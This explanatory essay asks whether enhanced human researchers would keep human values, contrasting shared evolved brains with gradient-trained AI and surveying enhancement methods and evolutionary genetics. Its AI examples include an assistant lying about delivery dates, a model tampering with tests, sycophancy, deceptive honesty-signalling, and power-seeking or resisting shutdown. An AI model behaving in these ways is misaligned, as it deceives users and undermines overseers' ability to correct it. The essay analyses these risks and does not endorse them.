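# Would enhanced human researchers keep human values? The argument from shared evolved brains

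## Who are the enhanced researchers, and why do their values matter?

Human intelligence amplification means raising people's intelligence well above what it would have been, by genetic or other biological means. Some of its keenest advocates support it because they worry about artificial intelligence. They expect AI systems far more capable than any person, doubt that today's researchers can make such systems safe, and would rather have a generation of smarter humans work on that problem than leave it to the AI systems themselves. No such enhanced humans exist yet, and whether anyone should trust them if they did depends a good deal on what they would want.

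Enhanced researchers would inherit the problem of alignment, which is making a powerful agent's goals and conduct acceptable to the people it affects. A system can be misaligned without being malicious. Suppose a company trains a sales assistant to maximize completed orders, and the assistant learns that lying about delivery dates brings in more of them. Its goal is close to what the company wanted, and making it more capable would only make it better at lying. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think humanity would by default lose control of any superhuman AI system. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) outlines their book's case. People also disagree about whose values such a system should serve. Yudkowsky and Soares grant this in *Aligned to whom?*, on the book's website,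 but call the question moot for now because nobody can get any particular goal into an AI system.

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case for smarter humans in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the same site, by comparing today's alignment researchers to alchemists. Alchemists felt sure they were close to making gold and had no internal sign that they were wrong. They argue that alignment researchers' feeling of having a solution is likewise poor evidence that they have one. Most sciences can tolerate this problem because researchers learn from failed experiments, but a failed superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Many AI researchers hope to get AI systems to do the alignment work, but Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system able to do it would already be dangerous and that people couldn't check its proposals. They think humans "one or two steps" beyond Einstein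 or the mathematician John von Neumann might manage it by catching their own rationalizations and no longer being systematically overconfident. They add that humans come "pre-aligned".

All of this assumes a halt to frontier AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares say enhanced researchers could not win a race against AI companies and would need years or decades without one. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt, co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes genetic engineering of future children. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he allows for a delay of at least 15 or 20 years while the children grow up. He thinks the work is worth doing even on short timelines. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system smarter than humans across the board) had a 10% chance of arriving each year, making the world safe in year 40 instead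 of year 50 would still cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. But the same assumption gives less than a 2% chance of reaching year 40 without AGI, so the plan is unlikely to work without a halt.

If enhancement did work, a small number of people would understand the most consequential technology better than anybody else and would have a large say in what it did. The rest of humanity could not easily check their reasoning, since they would have been enhanced because ordinary reasoning had fallen short. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen warns that a "morally deviating minority" might capture enhancement technology if few people had access to it, or that those with access might start to deviate. He proposes making enhancement widely available.

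### The proposed methods

The genetic proposals rest on two ideas from statistics. The first is heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024), the fullest survey of the options, puts the heritability of IQ above 70%. Nucleus Genomics, a company that scores embryos, gave a figure of 50% on New York subway banners, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). Heritability describes differences between people, so a figure of 70% does not mean that genes supply 70 of a person's 100 IQ points. For example, genes build the hand, but the heritability of finger number is close to zero, because nearly everyone's genes specify ten fingers and most people with fewer have had an accident.

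A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, often thousands. If each copy of a variant is associated with 0.2 IQ points, a person with two copies gets 0.4 points for that variant and a person with none gets zero. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns that such scores partly reflect where people live and how wealthy they are, and that they work poorly for people whose ancestry is missing from the training data.

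In embryo selection, a clinic makes several embryos by in vitro fertilization (IVF), scores each one and implants the one the parents choose. Nobody changes any DNA, so parents can only choose among embryos that differ by chance, and each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 500 only about 3. (A standard deviation, or SD, is a unit of spread equal to 15 points on an IQ scale.) The independent writer Gwern estimated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that choosing among ten embryos could add at most 9 IQ points. GeneSmith and kman (2025) put the gain from 500 embryos at about 12 points in *How to Make Superbabies*.

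Germline editing avoids this limit by changing the DNA of an embryo, or of cells that will give rise to one, so that the child carries the change in every cell and can pass it on. GeneSmith and kman model as many as 500 edits at once. Benson-Tilsen also includes methods that select whole chromosomes or run cells through several rounds of genetic reshuffling in a dish. He thinks the main obstacle is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. These marks must be right for an embryo to develop normally, and nobody yet knows how to set them.

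Adult gene editing would put IQ-raising variants into the brain cells of a grown person. Benson-Tilsen doubts it would do as much, because editors damage DNA, delivery into the brain is hard, many of the relevant genes have already had their effect, and the childhood windows for learning have closed.

Brain interfaces would use electrodes to link distant areas of one brain, or two people's brains, with connections faster than nerve fibers. Current implants offer fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that a large effect would take more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from.

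Brain emulation means scanning a human brain and running a simulation of it, which engineers could then speed up and improve. It is a borderline case of human enhancement. Benson-Tilsen considers it the method most likely to distort a person's values, and in *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) he says he would need to be convinced it was safe before backing any such project.

### How much smarter

Benson-Tilsen gives an optimistic ceiling of 2 or 3 SDs for adult editing, or 30 to 45 IQ points. For germline methods, he calculates a gain of 50 points. A polygenic score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ has a correlation with IQ of about √0.12, or roughly one third, so raising the score by 10 SDs raises expected IQ by about 3.3 SDs.

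He is aiming even higher, for many people 7 SDs above the mean, because he thinks alignment will require solving philosophical problems that nobody now alive could solve in the time available. A 50-point gain, unlike 7 SDs, doesn't specify a final level. It would take a child who would have had an IQ of 100 to 150, and one who would have had 130 to 180. On a bell curve, the rarities are as follows.

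| Level above the mean | IQ | About one person in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 SDs | 130 | 44 |
| 3 SDs | 145 | 740 |
| 3.3 SDs | 150 | 2,300 |
| 5.3 SDs | 180 | 20 million |
| 6 SDs | 190 | 1 billion |
| 7 SDs | 205 | 800 billion |

Among about eight billion people, the chance that even one would naturally reach 7 SDs is about 1 in 100. The bottom rows also have no measurements behind them. Test makers calibrate IQ tests on a few thousand people, so "an IQ of 205" is an extrapolation that no one could verify. The 50-point figure similarly assumes that thousands of tiny genetic effects keep adding up neatly in genomes far outside the observed range, which may be true. Benson-Tilsen stops at 7 SDs because he sees many risks in changing the process that makes humans any further than he has to.

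### Where the genetic methods stood in late 2026

Clinics can already offer embryo selection, but how well it works is disputed. In September 2026 Nucleus announced a model that, by its own account, separates the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos by 14.3 IQ points. Choosing the top embryo over an average one would add about half that, 7 points, or about 5 with five embryos. Freedom Bunker notes that researchers writing in *Cell* in 2019 had estimated gains of 3 and 2.5 points, respectively. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, which is the right sort of test because siblings mostly share a home and a neighborhood, so a score that distinguishes between them is less likely to reflect wealth or region. The score accounted for about 19% of the variance between siblings, after correcting for the unreliability of the underlying test.

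But predicting an average gain is easier than picking the cleverest child. A week before the launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded the previous December that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

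Editing is much further off. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes experiments at Cambridge and Columbia with base editing, a technique that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Base editing caused less chromosome damage than older methods, but some embryos took up the edit in only part of their cells, and both teams found unintended changes elsewhere in the genome. The law in 70 countries treats editing for reproduction as too dangerous. The experiments also targeted single well-studied genes, while editing for intelligence would take hundreds of edits.

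The commercial side is small and unstable. Two startups that planned to edit embryos, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have closed, according to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics has since launched Origin Genomics, which targets disease-causing genes. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes the field's overlap with the AI-risk community. Benson-Tilsen's project gathered about 100 people for a meeting on the subject at a Berkeley venue that is also a base for the rationalist community, where concern about AI is high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, planned $2–4 million in human enhancement grants for 2026. The one method now on sale yields perhaps 7 points, by the seller's figures, and the enhanced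 researchers the plan calls for remain hypothetical.

### Built-in drives and trained parameters

The case for preferring these people to AI systems depends on where each gets its wants. A human starts with drives, rewards and aversions that the genome builds in. Newborns like sugar and hate pain without being taught, and a baby cries when it loses sight of its mother. Values such as patriotism or vegetarianism come later, through learning. A person's motivational machinery is the set of brain systems that make some things rewarding and others painful, and so drive wanting, caring and avoiding. Much of it lies beneath the cortex, in structures that Benson-Tilsen calls "especially value-laden". A drive that everybody has can be thoroughly genetic but barely heritable, as fingers are, because heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences.

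Current AI systems get their dispositions from gradient training. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have made "Paris" more probable, then adjusts them all slightly in that direction. It repeats this process for an enormous number of examples. Later rounds reward whole answers or completed tasks in much the same way.

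Engineers don't write down a goal at any point in this procedure. The process selects parameters that yield good scores, and quite different motives may yield the same score. A model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests can earn that reward by fixing the code or by tampering with the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this when they say that developers "grow" AI systems rather than build them.

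### Three meanings of "human values"

People who say that an enhanced human would keep human values can mean quite different things, and it is easy to mistake an argument for one of these claims for an argument for another.

They may mean *human concerns*, which is caring about the kinds of things humans do, such as comfort, children, friendship, status, fairness and revenge. A mafia boss has human concerns. He dotes on his daughter, wants respect and broods over insults, and people can understand why he acts as he does. An AI system that wanted only to increase a certain number would lack these concerns.

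They may mean *good character*, which by common standards is being honest, reasonably kind, and unwilling to hurt others for gain. Most nurses would meet this standard, unlike the mafia boss.

Or they may mean *safety with power*: other people could let this person hold great power without coming to serious harm. This requires more than ordinary decency, which police, neighbors and rivals help to maintain. A conscientious headteacher running a country without courts or elections might force her idea of a good life on millions while meaning well. Safety with power requires sound judgment and a willingness to accept correction, as well as kindness. Yet it may not require human concerns at all. An autopilot cares about nothing, but pilots trust it, within limits, because it disengages on command.

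A shared brain is most directly a reason to expect enhanced researchers to have human concerns. Inferring good character also requires knowing how much people with ordinary human brains differ, and inferring safety with power requires knowing how they behave once nobody can stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares address all three, citing the brain architecture and emotions that enhanced humans would share with everyone else and the "basic prosocial motivations" of the smartest people. They are more cautious about power, and expect the problem to be tractable if the candidates start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. None of those conditions would be necessary if human concerns were enough. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, their appeal for collaborators, they add that people have some chance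 of telling kind people from the "somewhat sociopathic", which implies that someone can have a human brain and lack good character.

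## Why expect enhanced humans to keep human values?

Yudkowsky and Soares are comparing humans with AI systems, not claiming that every human deserves trust. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe an "enormous gulf" between people and AI systems in how they think and what they want, even when engineers have trained the AI to sound like a person. They see a similarly large gap in how well people can understand such systems. They think neither gap is likely to exist between ordinary people and "modestly smarter humans". Enhanced researchers would only have to become clever enough to work out how to build a superintelligence deliberately, instead of growing one by gradient training. They wouldn't have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger than their own.

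Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps.

1. Everyone is born with much the same innate drives, and an enhanced human would inherit them too.
2. Those drives develop into adult values through a human childhood, which an enhanced human would also have.
3. Enhancement would leave both the drives and the childhood nearly intact.
4. An enhanced human's values would therefore stay close to other people's.
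5. Gradient training gives an AI system neither human drives nor a human childhood, so nothing comparable keeps its values near ours.

### From shared drives to shared values

The claim about inheritance depends on whether all people share the same motivational machinery. The main reason to think they do is that a complex adaptation needs many genes working together, so its parts can't vary much from person to person.

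Drives are only a starting point for human values. Upbringing supplies much of the rest, but only because children are born equipped to respond to it. A written conversation between the blogger Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky includes the analogy of animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold doesn't contain the instructions for growing fur, and a lizard in the same weather won't grow any. The animal needs inborn machinery both to sense cold and to thicken its coat, which is more than a fixed coat would require.

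However, an enhanced child's upbringing might be unusual. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lists ways that enhancement could make AI risk worse, not all of which he believes. People who know they are enhanced may see themselves differently and change their minds about what they ought to work on. Others may try to recruit or persecute them. A girl who has known since she was six that strangers expect her to save the world has human drives and human parents, but her childhood is different from her classmates'. How much that matters depends on how inborn drives and upbringing combine to produce a person's values.

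The case that enhancement would leave most of a person unchanged rests largely on the fact that the methods in Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, apart from brain emulation, "take a normal human brain as the basic engine" and modify it. Researchers making an emulation would instead copy as much of a brain as they could, then fill the gaps by trying things until the simulation worked. The details that growth and upbringing settle in a child would then be whatever passed the researchers' tests. The parts beneath the cortex that matter most for values are also harder to model, because their structure is more varied.

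The other methods wouldn't aim to improve anyone's character either. Benson-Tilsen's definition of intelligence leaves out kindness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. An enhanced person would therefore be about as kind as she would have been without enhancement, unless whatever raised her intelligence also changed her motives. Benson-Tilsen concedes that some methods might affect interests or values directly. The third step therefore depends on whether raising intelligence changes what people value.

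Even if all of this is right, it shows only that enhanced people would have values like ordinary people's. Ordinary people include psychopaths and zealots, and their cultures disagree about a great deal. Values close to ours are reassuring only if human values vary fairly little. The fourth step therefore depends partly on what psychopathy shows about sharing a human brain, and on how much moral values differ between cultures.

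Ordinary human values may not prevent the harm, either. The people now building frontier AI have human brains and had human childhoods, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that work to kill everyone. Benson-Tilsen raises the possibility that enhanced children would grow up to join these developers, since the work is technical, ambitious and well paid, and warnings haven't stopped people from taking it up so far. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that the problem with today's developers is bad judgment more than bad values, and that enhancement would improve their successors' judgment. That may be true, but then the reassurance comes more from the enhanced researchers' intelligence than from their human brains.

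### What gradient training leaves out

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* that learning to predict all sorts of people is different from being one person. A language model has to continue a sermon, a ransom note and a soup recipe, and it can do this by predicting what each writer would put next, without wanting what any of them wants. The contrast between enhanced humans and AI may therefore hold even though language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing.

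*If AIs are trained on human data...*, another answer on the book's website, concedes that human data makes human-like concerns more likely, but not by enough. It compares this to monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the complete works of Shakespeare, especially if somebody corrects their typos, but still won't produce it. The comparison works only if human values are as small a target as *Hamlet*, and much of the disagreement is about whether they are.

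Viteri disagrees in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, arguing that for a sufficiently capable AI the training data and procedure matter more than the transistors or the architecture. He imagines training an AI in a way that resembles a human childhood in every relevant respect, with a loving family and peers to get along with, and expects that most alignment researchers would still predict an alien mind. A commenter replied that if a loving family raises a rock, it just sits there. An environment teaches a system nothing until something determines which situations count as rewards, and in a child the innate drives do that. Even so, the commenter adds, not all children turn out sociable, since some are psychopathic and others just awkward. Viteri counts the training procedure as part of nurture, so engineers could in principle supply human-like rewards if they knew how to specify them. Whether the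 motives of trained AI systems are in fact further from ours is partly an empirical question, and some evidence is now available.

### Altruism, slowness and institutions

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be a human alignment problem "in the weak sense", meaning the trouble that arises whenever some people act on behalf of others. An estate agent, for example, may prefer a quick sale to the best price for the owner. They think such problems matter much more in a group whose job is to create superintelligence, and they call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. So besides the shared brain, they rely on conditions meant to deal with these problems: visibly altruistic people, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution. They say this wouldn't necessarily be easy, but would be more feasible than having companies grow inscrutable minds with inhuman drives.

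These conditions suit some methods much better than others. A project could choose altruistic adults, enhance them a little at a time, and stop if they began to change. But Benson-Tilsen expects the plan to depend on germline methods rather than on editing adults. An embryo can't show altruism. It also gets the whole change at once, so enhancing people slowly would mean enhancing each generation a little more than the last, with each step taking 20 years or more.

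A project could instead screen enhanced people once they were adults. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay mainly about brain interfaces, suggests choosing people with long careers of helping others, good reports from close friends and relatives, and physical signs of empathy. It also suggests enhancing them in groups, to reduce the risk of a lone superintelligent person heading off in some strange direction. The essay acknowledges that this would still mean trusting the chosen people to be good. One commenter would also look for a record of keeping promises that required sacrifice, without expecting a reward, because kindness with no commitment to the people who already exist might turn into a wish to replace them with something happier. A 20-year-old prodigy would have little record of either helping others or keeping such promises.

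Screening staff also does nothing about enhanced people who work elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen thinks that reserving enhancement for the morally good is largely infeasible and ethically fraught, so he assumes it will be open to everyone. The project could then require altruism of its own researchers, but some of their rivals would be just as clever.

### Carlsmith's reservations

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more guarded version of the argument. In the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he groups brain emulation, biological enhancement and brain interfaces as "enhanced human labor", whose distinguishing feature is that it inherits human motivations by default. If an emulation didn't preserve those motivations, he would classify it as AI. Elsewhere he says only that the available techniques *might* give human-like values by default.

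He has practical doubts about the "by default" claim. A method that warped people's values too much would be much less useful, and an emulation that began with human motives would still have to keep them. It might even be easier to give an AI system desirable motives than to produce an emulation with them, because developers put far more deliberate effort into shaping an AI's motives.

Carlsmith also doubts that human motives would be enough. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because most goals are easier to reach with more of it, and he thinks this reasoning applies "with similar force" to human-like motives. He thinks people are comfortable living among other people largely because society limits what any one person can do. Humans have not routinely declined to take over when they had a good chance of succeeding. He thinks nobody should assume enhanced researchers would be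 safe if they had the same opportunities to seize control that people fear advanced AI will have. He adds that humans may be fairly nice by default but are not especially willing to let others shut them down or modify them. He questions whether shared values would hold once a few people had great power, without disputing that enhanced humans would share our evolved brains.

Carlsmith also finds alien drives in AI less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he grants that the concern "has real force", but he thinks AI systems of intermediate ability could be safe even if people would not be happy to see them pursue their goals to extremes. Enhanced humans look less safe on his account and AI systems somewhat safer, which narrows the gap between them.

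### Reading other people

Another argument for preferring humans is that their values are easier to judge. People evolved among other people and have had a long time to get good at judging one another. Most people get nervous when they lie and find it hard to act normally, and others notice. There is no reason to expect an AI system to share these tells. Its training also rewards it for making a good impression, and one known result is sycophancy, in which a model flatters its users or plays down inconvenient truths.

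Suppose 90% of honest job candidates and 30% of dishonest ones seem honest in a long interview. If a candidate seems honest, the odds that they are honest triple. But if training made every AI system seem honest, whatever its motives, an interviewer could not learn from the same interview whether a system was honest.

Similar reasoning applies to competence. Passing the bar exam is decent evidence that a person can practice law, because people who know what the exam covers usually know a lot that it doesn't cover. Passing is weaker evidence for an AI system, which may use a different method to pass and then make mistakes no lawyer would. Image classifiers, for example, can mistake the object in a photograph for something completely different after changes too small for a person to see.

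Familiarity gives enhanced humans an advantage, though the advantage probably shrinks as they get smarter. Con artists already deceive people of about their own ability. People's instincts for spotting liars evolved among liars of ordinary intelligence, and nobody knows how well they would work on someone with an IQ of 190. A commenter who works on gene editing, writing in the LessWrong forum discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, calls manipulation by enhanced people "somewhat of a concern", because smarter people will be better at getting what they want and people have long manipulated others to get it. Long acquaintance may be better evidence than an interview, since it is harder to keep up an act for 15 years in front of close family.

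### Nobody can analyze a brain either

Soares has argued that people should expect to be horrified by the details of any complicated system they don't understand. A commenter called jdp responded to this argument in a reply to Soares's post *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). jdp thinks the real disagreement is about how far anyone can trust a complex system without being able to take it apart and check how it works. In jdp's view, if the answer is "not nearly enough to trust a superintelligence", it should apply to enhanced brains and emulations too. Someone frightened of machines smarter than people could hardly be comfortable around humans with IQs over 300 and "normal status drives and animal instincts".

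The commenter, jdp, is mainly defending AI, and argues that neural networks are sturdier than Soares supposes. When researchers disable part of one, later parts often correct the resulting errors without retraining. The objection also supports this defense, because if a brain that nobody can analyze could become far more intelligent and stay benign, then AI can't be hopeless just because nobody can analyze it. Engineers can at least read every parameter of an AI system, which nobody can do with a brain.

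Defenders of enhancement need a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on understanding the mechanism, and they can argue that the change is small. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. They trusted it because so many people had taken it, and that experience was a better guide to a slightly larger dose than to an untested drug. Similarly, billions of people have lived with human brains, so everyone has some idea of what they do, and an enhanced brain would differ only slightly from them.

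AI developers can make a similar argument, because each new model is a step from an earlier one that many people have used. The defender's best answer is that the earlier model may have behaved well without anything like caring about people. If its good behavior came from a habit of producing text that pleases people, a more capable version might follow that habit in ways nobody would welcome. Most humans do care about other people to some extent, so enhancement could preserve that care.

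The size of the change depends on how one measures it. GeneSmith and kman model 500 edits, far fewer than the millions of places where any two unrelated people's genomes differ, and the edits would use variants that many people already carry. But the edits would all push in the same direction, while ordinary differences push in many. The gene-editing commenter notes that breeders have made chickens 40 SDs heavier than their wild ancestors. The birds have health problems, which the commenter blames on breeders who were happy to sacrifice health for growth. The same commenter, who is keen on enhancement, suspects that even an IQ of around 300 would require changes to "other aspects of human nature".

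So the argument that enhancement is a small change fails at jdp's figure of IQ 300, which is more than 13 SDs above the mean. It works much better for a child who would have had an IQ of 100 and has 150 instead, because about 3.5 million people have IQs at least that high, and we can study how they behave. But Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers a step or two beyond von Neumann, and Benson-Tilsen wants many people with IQs of 205, a level at which there is nobody to study.

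## Do all people share the same motivational machinery?

Two unrelated people differ at millions of places in their DNA, so it isn't obvious that everyone should have the same innate drives. The best-known argument that they do comes from the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990), who argue in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that sexual reproduction keeps any complicated biological machinery nearly identical from one person to the next. If so, an enhanced child would inherit the usual drives, and choosing among existing human genes could alter them only so much.

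### Why sex keeps complex designs alike

A complex adaptation, such as an eye or a liver, may need hundreds or thousands of genes working together. Every child gets a random half of each parent's genes. A child will therefore inherit an incomplete set unless both parents carry all of the genes the adaptation needs.

Tooby and Cosmides illustrate this with the sexes. Both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both the male and female designs, and a single gene on the Y chromosome determines which design develops. If only women carried the genes for a womb, fallopian tubes and milk, and only men carried the genes for male organs, each child would inherit a random assortment from both sets and would probably have neither set complete.

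The same reasoning applies to the brain. A system that produces fear, or attachment to a parent, has many parts that must work together, so nearly everybody must carry the genes that build it. The parts can still differ in degree from person to person. On this account, everyone has the machinery for aggression, but some people inherit a "shorter fuse". Stomachs similarly vary in size and acidity, but everyone has the same basic organ.

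Tooby and Cosmides think people vary genetically as much as they do mainly because of disease. A parasite species can go through nearly a million generations in one human lifetime, and it adapts to whichever proteins are most common among its hosts, so people with rarer proteins are harder to infect. They compare this to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The occupants would find the layouts identical, but termites could eat only the wooden house. Heritable differences in personality would then be mostly a side effect of differences in proteins, which make many tiny, random changes to a brain design that everyone shares.

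The theory also predicts that people will vary most in whatever mattered least to survival and reproduction. For example, people differ more in their fashions and religions than in their desire to breathe. This offers limited reassurance about enhanced researchers, because nobody worries that they will lose such basic desires, and the values that vary more can still matter a great deal. People have fought many wars over religion.

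### Six genes at ten percent

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a shorter version that starts from how adaptations evolve. Evolution adds genes one at a time. If gene B is useful only when gene A is present, selection hardly favors B until A is common.

He asks the reader to imagine an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried by 10% of people, independently of the others. The chance that one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Almost nobody who carries one of the genes benefits from it, so none of them spreads. If 99% of people carried each gene, about 94% (0.99⁶) would have the whole adaptation.

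The more genes an adaptation needs, the more common each one must be. If an adaptation needed 1,000 genes and 99% of people carried each one, only about one person in 23,000 would have them all. For 90% of people to have the full set, about 99.99% would have to carry each gene. This calculation exaggerates somewhat because it treats one missing gene as fatal to the whole system, while many biological systems still work, though less well, with a damaged part. But a design that depends on hundreds of uncommon genes could not realistically persist across generations.

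Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein had very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot. Einstein may have had a dozen lucky genetic variants that worked well together, and each of his children would have inherited about half of them. This is encouraging for supporters of genetic enhancement because it suggests that exceptional intelligence doesn't require a different brain design.

A commenter on the essay objected that B can spread even if only 20% of people carry A, provided B does no harm in the other 80%. Selection for B would only be five times weaker. That seems right, but if A stayed at 20%, B would keep spreading until nearly everyone had it, and so would any later genes that depended on A. Nearly everyone would then carry these genes, and A would act as a switch that determined who developed the machinery. Tooby and Cosmides had already allowed for this outcome.

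### What this implies for an enhanced child

Embryo selection only chooses among combinations of two parents' genes, and those genes have already produced two people with ordinary drives. Editing an embryo to carry variants that are common elsewhere in the population is similar, because millions of people already live with each variant. Either method might change how fearful a child is, but it shouldn't give her a motive that no human has ever had.

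The argument explains why evolution hasn't produced people with a different design, but it doesn't quite show that gene editing couldn't. Tooby and Cosmides note that when engineers make a major change to a car, they change many parts at once so that everything still fits. Random mutation almost never produces such coordinated changes. Gene editors could, in principle, if they understood the brain well enough to design a new motive and make all the necessary edits together. Nobody understands the brain that well, and people who pick variants for their association with IQ aren't trying to design new motives. Five hundred edits chosen that way are extremely unlikely to combine into a new drive.

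They are more likely to stop existing parts from working properly together. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish small changes, which make a system run slightly better or worse, from changes large enough to stop it. They don't say how many small changes in the same direction would amount to a large one. Suppose 500 variants raise intelligence, and 75% of people carry each one. A typical person has about 375 of them, and nearly everyone has between 345 and 405. Evolution has thoroughly tested each variant, and most small combinations of them, but it has never tested a person with all 500. If some of those variants also affect how strongly people feel fear or affection, we can infer little about their combined effect from experience with ordinary humans.

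Variants that no human has carried are riskier, because even their individual effects are untested in people. Editing also still causes unintended changes elsewhere in the genome, which amount to new mutations and carry the same risk. Yudkowsky makes an exception for single mutations that knock out a complex system altogether, which can happen even when everyone shares the same design.

### Switches and stable mixtures

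Some species do have more than one design within a sex. The biologist David Sloan Wilson raised one example against Tooby and Cosmides in 1994, and the philosopher Buller repeats it in *Evolutionary Psychology*, a critique of their program. Males of one marine isopod, a small crustacean, come in three sizes. Large males guard harems inside sponges, small males sneak past them, and medium males look like females and copy their courtship, so the large males let them in. All three types reproduce equally well, and the differences between them are genetic.

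Frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait is more advantageous the rarer it is, can maintain a mixture like this indefinitely. If nearly every male guarded a harem, a sneak would have plenty of harems to raid and few competitors. As sneaks multiplied, each would do worse, until sneaking worked no better than guarding. The same might happen among people. A cheat does better among trusting neighbors than among other cheats, so natural selection might preserve both types.

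Buller considers the isopods a clear violation of the recombination argument. They are a bigger problem for the claim that each sex has only one human nature than for the reasoning about recombination. Reproduction can break up a set of 1,000 cooperating genes but not a single gene, so one gene can safely switch between two designs if everybody carries the genes for both. Tooby and Cosmides agree, but they expected such switches to be rare in human personality because a gene commits a person to one design at conception. A child who can respond to her surroundings does better, since she can be aggressive where other people exploit the meek and peaceful where they punish aggression. Buller, following Wilson, replies that there could still be many switches. The mathematics of recombination can't settle this, so the question is whether anyone has found such a switch in human personality.

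Tooby and Cosmides proposed three tests. The traits must fit together as a coherent strategy, the strategy must become less successful as more people adopt it, and the predicted share of people using it must match the actual share in the population. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that had passed all three. Psychopathy, which some researchers regard as an evolved strategy of this kind, would be the most worrying candidate.

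A switch would also make common variants less reassuring, because a common variant could make a large difference to whoever had it, not just a small adjustment. An edit that flipped the switch would keep the child within the human range, but perhaps at an unwelcome end of it.

### Harmful mutations or balanced alternatives?

Most heritable differences are matters of degree, and biologists disagree about why they persist. Tooby and Cosmides thought most of them had no consistent effect on reproduction. Penke, Denissen and Miller (2007) argue in *Evolution, Genes, and Inter-disciplinary Personality Research* that this can't be true of personality. They cite a calculation that, given the likely size of ancestral populations, a trait unaffected by natural selection could have a correlation with reproductive success of no more than 0.0055. The few studies that have measured the correlation between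 personality and reproduction found it to be far larger.

One proposal attributes differences in intelligence to mutation-selection balance, in which new harmful mutations arise about as fast as selection removes old ones. Everybody carries some of these mutations, and more intelligent people tend to carry fewer or milder ones. The same proposal attributes differences in personality to balancing selection, in which different levels of a trait do better in different circumstances. For example, boldness might help in a year of plenty, and caution in a year of raids.

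Inbreeding offers a way to tell these apart. Children of related parents are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful mutation, so inbreeding should worsen any trait that mutations mostly damage. Data on intelligence fit this pattern. In 2007 there were no comparable data on personality. Replying to commentaries on their model that year, Penke and colleagues agreed that it wasn't conclusive.

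*Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality* later reported that, among more than 8,000 people, those with more inbreeding in their ancestry had less socially desirable scores on three of four personality dimensions. This suggests that harmful mutations do contribute to personality variation. Penke and Jokela (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, still favored balancing selection for most personality traits, though both may well play a part.

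If less intelligent people mostly carry more harmful mutations, then removing those mutations would be a repair, and there is no obvious reason why a repair should make anyone less kind. That would be the best case for the claim that enhancement leaves values alone. But selection keeps the most harmful mutations rare, and today's polygenic scores rely mainly on common variants, so a clinic that uses them is mostly not making such repairs. If balancing selection maintains differences in personality, there would be nothing to repair. Neither a timid person nor a reckless one would be defective, so editors would have no correct personality to aim for.

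The same study of 8,000 people found that the added effects of common genetic variants accounted for only 7.2% of the variation in personality on average. A score built from such variants could therefore predict very little about a child's temperament. Parents who chose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ would have no good way to select for kindness as well.

### Milk, guppies and foxes

Evolutionary psychologists often add that humans spent nearly all their history as hunter-gatherers, so farming and cities came too late to change the mind much. Wilson objects, and Buller agrees, that the important question is how much can change in the roughly 400 generations since farming began, not what proportion of human history they make up. When researchers moved guppies from streams with many predators to streams with few, the fish evolved within 18 generations to mature later and at a larger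 size.

Human bodies have changed in that time. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* summarizes a contested book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, which argues that minds have changed too. Ancient skeletons suggest that 7,000 to 8,000 years ago nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene variant that lets adults digest milk, and about 80% of people there have it now. The book's claims about psychology are much more speculative. They rest on signs of recent selection in genes that are active in the brain, and nobody knows what most of those changes do. Even Cochran and Harpending accept that there probably hasn't been enough time for new complex adaptations. They argue for adjustments to existing mechanisms, so recent selection is a weak objection to the claim that everyone has the same mechanisms.

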